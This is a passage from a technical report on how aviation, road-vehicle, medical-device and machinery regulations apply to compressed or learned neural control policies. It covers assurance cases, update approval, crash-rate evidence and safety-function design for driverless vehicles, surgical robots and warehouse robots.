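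Under proposed Issue 03, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the proposal's opening chapters. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Such a rule would give some weight to the average improvement from a collision-avoidance network that prevents many collisions but causes a few new ones. The applicant would still have to identify the new collisions and account for them in the safety assessment.

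## What is asked of automated road vehicles

EASA's guidance applies to the network itself, whereas road regulators mostly judge the whole automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that together do all the driving. The manufacturer has to argue that this system, with the compressed policy as one of its components, is safe enough in its operating domain.

### The rules in October 2026

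In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Countries voted on the same requirements twice because they belong to two different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement, whose parties include the United States and China, is a template that each country may turn into its own law.

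The binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object within six months. This seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

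| Rule | Required safety | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (draft) | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Type-approval authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than manual driving in comparable service | Type-approval authority |
| Great Britain (principles in draft) | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Type-approval authority, then the transport secretary |
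| United States | No federal level specific to automated driving | The manufacturer; some states also require permits |

The EU already has its own rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It originally covered automated parking, as well as vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route. The European Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated text dates from March 2026.

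American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles in advance, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. It also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The federal standards were written for cars with drivers, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 of them apply to vehicles without one.

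States regulate drivers and the operation of vehicles, so some require a permit for driverless testing or taxi service. California suspended the permits of the operator Cruise in October 2023, after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over.

The United States can adopt the UN template only through its own rulemaking. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot incorporate the template must give its reasons in writing.

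### How safe the system must be

The EU regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

The rule for failure-free tests requires about 30 million hours of driving without a death to support that figure. China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025. If they all drove round the clock, they would cover those hours in five months, but they belong to several companies and run different software, so the result would not support the figure for any one system.

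The UN and British standard for automated vehicles is to drive as safely as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. If careful drivers crash half as often as average drivers, an automated fleet with 30 per cent fewer crashes than average would fail the standard.

There is no agreed figure for how often careful drivers crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept of a careful driver, with no approach preferred. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard using different comparison drivers, and an assessor would have to judge whether each choice was fair.

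The UK Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026) records disagreement about how high the safety standard should be. Some respondents considered it too low, given what automated vehicles can do. Industry respondents said a higher standard would not be measurable or realistic. Members of the public who attended workshops described careful driving in terms of how a vehicle behaves rather than crash statistics, so a fleet with few crashes could still seem careless to them.

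### Requirements that a policy can be tested against

The EU regulation also sets some requirements as numbers. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above a threshold. The regulation's figures correspond to

$$T=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the braking rate, $\rho$ is the time the system takes to start braking, and $\tau$ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle with belted passengers, $\beta$ is 6 metres per second squared, $\rho$ is 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers may be standing, the vehicle has to brake more gently and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds.

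This requirement leaves little room for a slower reaction after compression. If a compressed policy started braking 0.2 seconds later than the formula assumes, the vehicle would need another 3.3 metres. At the threshold, it would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 23 km/h.

Other requirements are less strict than they may appear. At up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at walking pace in full view. If something hides the pedestrian, the system only has to reduce the impact speed by 20 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could comply and still hit them at 30 km/h.

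The manufacturer must also devise scenarios for foreseeable dangers that the regulation does not list, and document how it did so. It must report the uncertainty of its validation results, and the authority assesses whether its simulations are credible.

The UN regulation relies less on fixed tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (another name for an assurance case) and monitoring in service, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This gives a manufacturer more freedom to choose suitable evidence for a neural network, but makes the result depend more on the assessor's skill.

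### Whether the rules cover learned policies

The EU regulation applies to the "hardware and software" that perform the driving task, without distinguishing hand-written rules from a trained network, or imitation learning from reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore seek road approval for a learned policy, including one trained by reinforcement learning, which EASA's guidance does not yet cover.

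UN experts have discussed learned systems separately. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in 2022 the French delegation raised concerns about transparency, and the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, preferred narrow AI and supervised learning. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in 2023 an expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised considering a general ban on online learning, in which a vehicle's network keeps changing while it drives. Such a ban would not affect an ordinary compressed policy, because its weights are fixed.

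### The standards behind the approval

Manufacturers use voluntary industry standards to organise their evidence, and four are especially relevant.

- **ISO 26262** deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether people could control it. The result sets how rigorous development must be, from level A to level D, the strictest. (In aviation, level A is the strictest.)
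- **ISO 21448** deals with systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number they don't yet know about.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, builds on both standards for components that use AI. It addresses safety requirements, training data, verification and monitoring in operation.
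- **UL 4600** describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It does not set a pass mark for driving performance.

Compression can cause problems of the first two kinds. The 8-bit driving policy that stopped at a line and never moved again had no broken part, so engineers would naturally analyse its failure under ISO 21448. If a bug had made the conversion program write the wrong weights, that would be a malfunction under ISO 26262, which also requires engineers to consider how far they can trust their software tools.

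A newer document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, gives guidance for complete systems. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published.

### An assurance case for a compressed driving policy

*AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lists what a safety case report would contain: a description of the vehicle and its operation, a safety analysis, test results, evidence of safety management, and an argument that connects them. The table applies this list to an imaginary shuttle bus that drives a fixed route with an 8-bit policy compressed from a larger one. The top claim is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on that route.

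| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operating domain is complete, and the shuttle detects when it is leaving it | Route survey, limits on weather and light, tests at those limits |
| The developer has identified the hazards | Analyses under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, accident records |
| Perception gives the policy adequate inputs | Detection tests by distance, weather and type of road user |
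| The compressed policy preserves every required behaviour | Closed-loop tests of the final 8-bit file on the shuttle's computer |
| The shuttle can stop safely if the policy fails | Proof of the safety monitor, tests with deliberately introduced faults |
| The developer will find and correct problems in service | Audit of safety management, monitoring plan |

The claim about compression should name the required behaviours, such as braking for a vehicle that cuts in, stopping at a line and moving off again. Claiming that "the compressed policy behaves like the original" would encourage people to offer a similarity score as evidence, and such scores were a poor guide to safety in the driving study.

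An engineer can then break it down further:

1. The list of required behaviours covers the hazards found in the analysis.
2. The final 8-bit file shows each behaviour in closed loop, including at the limits of the operating domain.
3. The shuttle's computer produces the same outputs as the test computer, and produces them in time.
4. Nobody changed the file after the test, and the results allow for the number of versions tried.

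Numbers can connect these tests to the top claim. Suppose the developer allows cut-ins to account for a tenth of the indicative limit, or $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour. Suppose also that a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 1,000 hours, and that one in 100 of the resulting collisions would kill someone. If the policy fails in a share $p$ of these cut-ins, then

$$10^{-3}\times p\times10^{-2}\le10^{-8}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\le10^{-3}$$

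About 3,000 collision-free cut-ins in a realistic simulator would support this limit. The assumed rates need evidence too, because if dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common on the route, the test has to be ten times as long.

Someone other than the developer should look for such weak points. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, asks in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) whether qualified independent auditors have passed the safety case. Under the EU regulation, the authority or its technical service uses spot checks and tests to confirm that the argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer has done what the argument describes. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

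### Every recompression is a software update

Pruning an approved policy further or converting it to fewer bits creates a new version of the vehicle's software. The EU regulation covers software updates through UN Regulation No. 156. The manufacturer must have a process for identifying the software on each vehicle and for assessing whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before installing the update.

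In 2022, the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval is subject to approval. A recompressed driving policy fits that description because it chooses the vehicle's actions.

The weak point is that the manufacturer makes the first assessment. A team that converts a policy to 8 bits only to save memory may assume the change will not affect driving. Such a change caused the stop-line failures in the driving study. It would be safer to treat every recompression as relevant to approval and repeat the closed-loop tests for the compression claim. The evidence for the route, the hazards and the sensors would often remain valid.

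The UN group may later clarify how large a change must be before it needs a new approval, since GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics the group still has to work on. The guidance to accompany the UN rules was also unfinished in the spring, and a further draft was due in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

Vehicles must also record which software version was running during certain events, so an investigator can compare crashes before and after an update. The 2022 EU list includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. It omits running a stop line without hitting anything and waiting too long at one. A manufacturer that wants to detect these effects of compression has to monitor for them separately.

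In the United States, the manufacturer decides whether the updated vehicle is safe enough to release, with no federal approval to renew. NHTSA can act if it finds a defect.

### Distilled models in commercial taxis

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has described training large teacher models and distilling them into smaller student models that can run in the car. A separate onboard layer acts as a guard by checking the driving plans the system produces, and in city traffic this guard also depends on perception. Waymo's description of the design is not evidence of how much a student loses compared with its teacher.

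The fleet's crash record is more useful evidence. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. A separate study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles.

| Outcome | Reduction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 85% | Human drivers |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% | Human drivers |
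| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% | Human drivers |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 82% | Human drivers |
| Property damage claims | 88% | Overall driving population |
| Bodily injury claims | 92% | Overall driving population |

These results are encouraging, but outsiders have checked them only in part. Peer reviewers can assess the method and whether the comparison is fair, but they do not normally reinvestigate each crash. The insurance study applied a peer-reviewed method to data that Waymo provided.

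The department gives no confidence intervals, which matter most for the rarer outcomes. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had three, the reduction would be 85 per cent. But with so few crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 56 to 97 per cent, even if the figure of 20 were exact.

The record provides little evidence about deaths, because at the average American rate human drivers would be involved in only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

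The comparison with average drivers also does not show whether the fleet meets the standard of a careful driver. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an ideal human driver who is never distracted or tired, and the department considers this model closer to that standard. The department also warns that the findings concern one operator and may not apply to others, or to future services in Britain.

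Waymo updated its software repeatedly over those miles, so the record covers a series of versions. It supports the claim that the company's process has produced safe vehicles, but the newest student model may have driven only a small part of the distance.

### Averages and rare situations

Critics object that a good average can hide danger in an unusual situation, as it did with ACAS Xu. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes and an automated fleet has 15 over the same distance. If one of the human drivers' crashes and ten of the fleet's happen in the same rare situation, the fleet has 85 per cent fewer serious crashes overall but ten times as many in that situation.

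In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, where children may be crossing. The fault could not have shown up in crash statistics until a car hit someone.

Developers can reply that people also receive licences without being tested in every rare situation, and that simulation can test automated vehicles in far more of these situations. The department argues that a standard above careful and competent driving would probably slow deployment and so delay the expected reduction in casualties. It also considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions.

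This is a good argument for allowing a fleet on the road when its overall record is much better than human drivers', but a weaker one for deploying a particular compressed model, because the developer can keep the previous version in service while testing the new one. If the new version only saves memory or computing time, delaying it does not take a safer vehicle off the road.

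## What is asked of surgical and warehouse robots

Road regulators judge automated vehicles against a careful human driver, but surgical and warehouse robots have no equivalent benchmark. Medical regulators weigh a device's benefits to patients against its risks, while machinery standards limit the failure rate of the parts that protect people. As a result, a learned policy can already control a warehouse robot with little direct scrutiny, whereas a regulator would have to assess the policy as part of a surgical robot.

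### How much surgical robots do on their own

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 surgical robots and graded their autonomy on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
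| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4 and 5, high and full autonomy | Operates with little or no human involvement | 0 |

The three Level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon reviews the automated actions or plan and decides what the robot should carry out.

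According to their FDA records, two of the 49 robots used machine learning, and only to help locate the patient's anatomy, move the camera and take measurements. Three other manufacturers advertised machine learning on their websites but did not mention it in their FDA summaries.

*Surgery 4.0* rates the autonomy of bone milling and laser eye surgery higher, at Level 4 of a similar scale, because the machine removes the tissue itself. The two accounts differ mostly in their labels, since in both the robot carries out a programmed sequence that a surgeon has approved.

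*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. A bone-milling robot generates a plan and executes it, but the surgeon selects the plan before the robot executes it. A learned policy would also take over selection, because it selects a new movement several times a second, so the surgeon could only monitor.

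### Learned policies on animal tissue

The best-known learned surgical policy is SRT-H, which Kim, Chen and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University, described in *Science Robotics* in 2025. It combines an upper policy that gives instructions in words, including corrections when something has gone wrong, with a lower policy that turns them into movements. The team reports that this design made the robot better at recovering from mistakes.

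GDN Online reports that the robot was trained on videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from pig cadavers. The researchers then tested it on eight gallbladders taken from other pigs with the livers attached. It completed the clipping and cutting steps on all eight without a surgeon intervening. By the rule for failure-free trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The organs also had no blood flow and did not move with breathing.

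Tests on live animals began earlier, with a robot called STAR. *From the operating room to the cloud* reports that STAR joined sections of pig intestine under supervision in 2016. In a keyhole version of the operation on four pigs, STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports testing a learned policy on four live rabbits. The policy controlled two robot arms and an electrosurgical instrument, which cuts or seals tissue with an electric current. It completed the appendix removal in three of the rabbits.

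In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked that the starting position resembled the training demonstrations, told the policy which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any time. In the three successful cases, the policy was in control for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds, about 66 seconds in total. In the fourth case, one arm started in an awkward joint position, and a safety limit stopped it before any command from the policy reached tissue. One failure in four attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 75 per cent.

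A count of completed operations also leaves out much of what matters to a patient. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* recommends separate scores for technical performance, quality of movement, compliance with safety limits and clinical validity. *From the operating room to the cloud* describes the evidence for autonomous surgery with AI as still mostly preclinical, so there are few operations on people to score so far.

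### The American routes to market

FDA has three main routes for devices that need its authorisation:

- **510(k) clearance** requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate.
- **De Novo classification** is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is the strictest route, for high-risk devices.

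None of the routes sets a general failure rate like the ones used in aviation. A 510(k) applicant compares its device with the predicate. In the other two routes, FDA looks for reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which involves weighing the likely benefits against the risks.

Of the 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical test data, including all three Level 3 robots. The researchers warn about "predicate creep", in which each new device differs only slightly from the last, but the differences add up to a much more complex machine. They mention speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots will need premarket approval.

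FDA's guidance on AI covers any device software that implements an AI model, so it includes policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Europe's current aviation guidance excludes. FDA has also drafted guidance on managing such software over its lifetime and on what to include in a marketing submission. Greenlight Guru's *FDA Guidances on AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) listed this guidance as a draft in May 2025.

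### Agreeing on model changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has exempted changes that FDA has already authorised in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers what a plan must include, how FDA reviews it under each submission route and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

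The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides a predetermined change control plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. The table applies this structure to a hypothetical robot that dissects soft tissue, whose maker wants to prune its policy and convert it to 8 bits.

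| Part of the plan | What the maker would have to write |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Which layers change, how many units the maker removes, the new number format, the processors it will run on, and the reason for each change |
| Data | Which recordings serve for retraining and calibration, and how the team keeps the test cases separate |
| Retraining | The pruning rule, the loss, and what triggers work on a new version |
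| Performance evaluation | Closed-loop tests of the final file on the robot's own computer and arms, with pass marks set in advance |
| Updates | Installation only between operations, a check of the stop function afterwards, notice to surgeons, and a way to restore the old version |
| Impact assessment | The risks of pruning alone, of quantization alone, and of both together |

FDA might still refuse to allow compression in a plan. The changes it describes as suitable mostly improve the device's performance, let it accept new inputs or adapt it to a particular group of patients. But FDA also accepts changes that are meant to maintain safety and effectiveness, or that let the device work with new compatible hardware. If retraining changes the number of units or layers, the maker has to justify each change. FDA recommends discussing a plan with its reviewers before submitting it, which would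 be sensible here.

The impact assessment has to cover combinations of changes. In the driving study, pruning with distillation was harmless alone, as was quantization to 8 bits, but together they caused failures at the stop line. A maker that assessed pruning and quantization only separately could miss such a failure.

The maker must also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. If each version were compared only with the one before, and the plan allowed it to complete 2 per cent fewer procedures, the robot could pass five updates and still complete about 10 per cent fewer procedures than the device FDA authorised.

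Even a modest pass mark requires many test runs. Suppose the original policy completes 95 per cent of test dissections and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. If the compressed policy is equally good, the maker needs about 1,470 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that dangerous cuts occur in no more than one run in 1,000, the maker would need about 3,000 runs without one. The maker could not do this many runs on live animals, so it would have to use a simulator or artificial tissue and show that the substitute resembles real surgery closely enough.

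Recorded operations could not replace these runs. FDA asks makers to consider whether testing on a database is enough when a user interacts with the device or the software controls hardware. It is not enough for a policy that moves instruments, because the policy works in a closed loop. FDA also asks how makers will avoid bias if they reuse test data, as a team that tries many compressed versions is likely to do.

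If a version misses a pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and must not install that version. A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, because FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. If the original policy relies on the surgeon to specify the phase of the operation, an update that lets the policy detect the phase itself would probably need a new submission.

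Another rule limits predicate creep. If a new device's predicate is a robot with a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the robot as FDA authorised it, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### The European rules for surgical robots

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker must reduce risks as far as possible and show that the remaining risks are acceptable given the benefits to patients. The regulation sets no maximum failure rate, and it covers software whether or not the maker trained it.

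Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker must tell the notified body about substantial changes it plans and may need approval before making them. Compressing a policy that controls a cutting instrument could easily count as a substantial change. The regulation has no direct equivalent of the FDA's change plan.

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. A later change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. A provider could therefore describe pruning and quantization in its first application, but would still have to meet the Medical Device Regulation's separate rules on device changes. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

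### Performance levels for machinery

For warehouse robots, the safety target applies to individual safety functions, such as stopping when a person is in the way. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls, defines five performance levels.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
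| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Engineers choose the level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. If a hazard could cause serious injury and people are often exposed to it, level d is required when they have a reasonable chance of avoiding it, and level e when they do not.

A dangerous failure here means that the safety function would not work if needed. It leads to an injury only if a person is in danger before anyone discovers the fault. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 6 million hours a year, so at level d a given safety function would fail dangerously between 0.6 and 6 times a year across the fleet.

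As in aviation, this calculation covers random hardware failures, not a trained network's errors. The usual development process for safety software is also poorly suited to trained weights. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, offers advice on the problem but sets no requirements that a maker could certify against.

Two further standards apply the performance levels to robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition is more explicit about the level of reliability each safety function needs. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and adds cybersecurity requirements. It does not cover medical robots.

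ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including many of the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. It requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d. Testers check detection with two cylinders. One is 200 millimetres in diameter and 600 long, and lies across the truck's path to roughly represent a person lying down. The other is 70 millimetres in diameter and 400 high, and stands upright to roughly represent a person's leg.

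These test objects make "detect a person" a requirement that a simple sensor can meet. A laser scanner only has to detect something of that size at a certain distance, without recognising it as a person.

### Keeping the learned planner out of the safety function

The usual warehouse robot therefore has a certified scanner and safety controller that work independently of the software that plans its route:

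1. The planner, which may be a neural network, requests a speed and direction.
2. The safety controller measures the robot's actual speed and selects a protective zone long enough for it to stop.
3. The scanner reports any object inside that zone.
4. The controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, whatever the planner has requested.

The scanner, the controller, the speed sensors and the brakes must together reach performance level d. The planner doesn't need a performance level, because a bad route can bring the robot close to a person but cannot prevent it from stopping. An engineer can therefore prune or quantize the planner without reassessing the stop function, as long as the robot's maximum speed, load and braking stay the same.

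This works only if the planner cannot influence the safety function. For example, if the controller chose a zone based on the speed the planner reported, a wrong report could make the zone too short. Docking is a common difficulty because a robot has to shrink or switch off part of its zone to get close to a shelf. If the planner decides when to do so, it becomes part of the safety function. Engineers can avoid this by having certified sensors confirm that the robot is at a permitted docking point.

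The scanner usually covers only a flat plane near the floor, so it can miss a raised fork or a person leaning into the robot's path from above. It also does not prevent a tall load from toppling when the robot turns sharply. The designer needs other measures for these hazards, such as a separate speed limit for turns.

Amazon uses a learned model in this kind of role. In 2025, it announced that a model called DeepFleet would coordinate its more than one million warehouse robots and reduce their travel time by 10 per cent. Amazon can check this efficiency claim by comparing travel times before and after an update, without proving anything about the network.

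### The Machinery Regulation and components that learn

A maker may still want a neural network inside the safety function. A scanner stops the robot for a stray box just as it does for a person. A camera and a trained network might tell them apart and avoid many unnecessary stops, but the network would then be responsible for detecting people.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as systems with such behaviour that are built into a machine. For many other kinds of machinery, the maker can assess its own product.

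The regulation also says that the controls of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not cause it to act outside its defined task and movement space, and that it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The maker must make sure that software-based safety systems record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

It is not entirely clear whether the phrase "self-evolving" covers compressed networks. A maker could argue that the rule does not apply to a network with frozen weights, because it no longer changes. But the network's behaviour came from machine learning, and its errors are as hard to predict as those of a network that keeps learning. A maker should settle the question with a notified body before designing the product around the narrower reading.

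The obligations that follow compression depend on whether the network performs a safety function. Under the regulation, a change is a substantial modification if the maker did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations. Quantizing a route planner would not normally qualify if the robot's safety scanner is unchanged. Quantizing a network that detects people could make it miss someone, so the maker would have to repeat the safety assessment and inform the notified body that approved the original.

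### Where stopping is not safe

The warehouse solution depends on two conditions: a simple sensor can recognise the danger, and stopping removes it. Surgery often fails to meet either.

A surgical robot is supposed to touch the patient, so closeness alone does not indicate danger. The duct to be cut and the artery to be spared may lie a few millimetres apart, and a guard would have to distinguish them. Bone is an easier case because it is rigid. Once the robot has located it, conventional software can keep the cutting tool inside a fixed boundary. Soft tissue stretches and shifts as the robot pulls on it, so a boundary drawn before the operation soon becomes wrong. A guard that follows the tissue probably needs learned perception.

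Simple guards that limit force, speed and joint position still help, and they don't require any knowledge of anatomy. One such limit stopped the arm in the fourth rabbit before the policy could act, but the operation on the tissue had not yet begun, so stopping was harmless.

Stopping partway through an operation can be dangerous. If a robot freezes while holding tissue under tension, any movement of the patient can tear the tissue. If it lets go, it may expose a bleeding vessel it was holding closed. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports that a robot under a veterinarian's control stalled for 3.7 minutes during a gallbladder operation on a live pig and needed a software restart. No learned policy was involved, and the animal was monitored for a week afterwards. But a patient with a bleeding artery could not wait 3.7 minutes.

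A safe stop in surgery therefore has to be a sequence of actions. The robot might switch off the electrosurgical current at once, hold the tissue with limited force and hand control to the surgeon, who must be ready to continue by hand. In the rabbit operations, the policy made five decisions a second and fired the current for a total of 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per operation. If a surgeon took 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and intervene, the policy would make seven or eight more decisions in that time. It could also fire the current for up to 1.5 seconds more, half the total in the operation that used the least.

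Warehouse robot arms raise a milder form of the problem. If an arm loses power, brakes can hold its joints, but a gripper that relies on electricity or suction may drop its load. Designers can use grippers that stay closed without power, or keep people out of the area below. These are conventional measures, so the learned policy can usually stay outside the safety function.

Humanoid robots are a harder case because they need power and constant control to stay upright. Machinery engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power immediately, stopping it under control and then cutting the power, and stopping it with the power still on. The first makes a standing humanoid fall. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, and the pole can strike anyone within 1.7 metres. A safety zone would have to include that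 distance as well as the stopping distance.

If the robot instead stops with the power on, the software that balances it becomes part of the safety function. In many humanoids that software is a learned policy, so the engineer must again prove something about a neural network. A controlled crouch before the power goes off would reduce the danger, but the robot still has to balance on the way down. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to remain stable.

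A humanoid surgical robot would present both difficulties. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (July 2026) reported that humanoid robots had performed two operations on pigs. If a learned policy ever controls such a robot during surgery on a person, its backup will have to keep the robot standing and the patient's tissue safe until a surgeon can take over.
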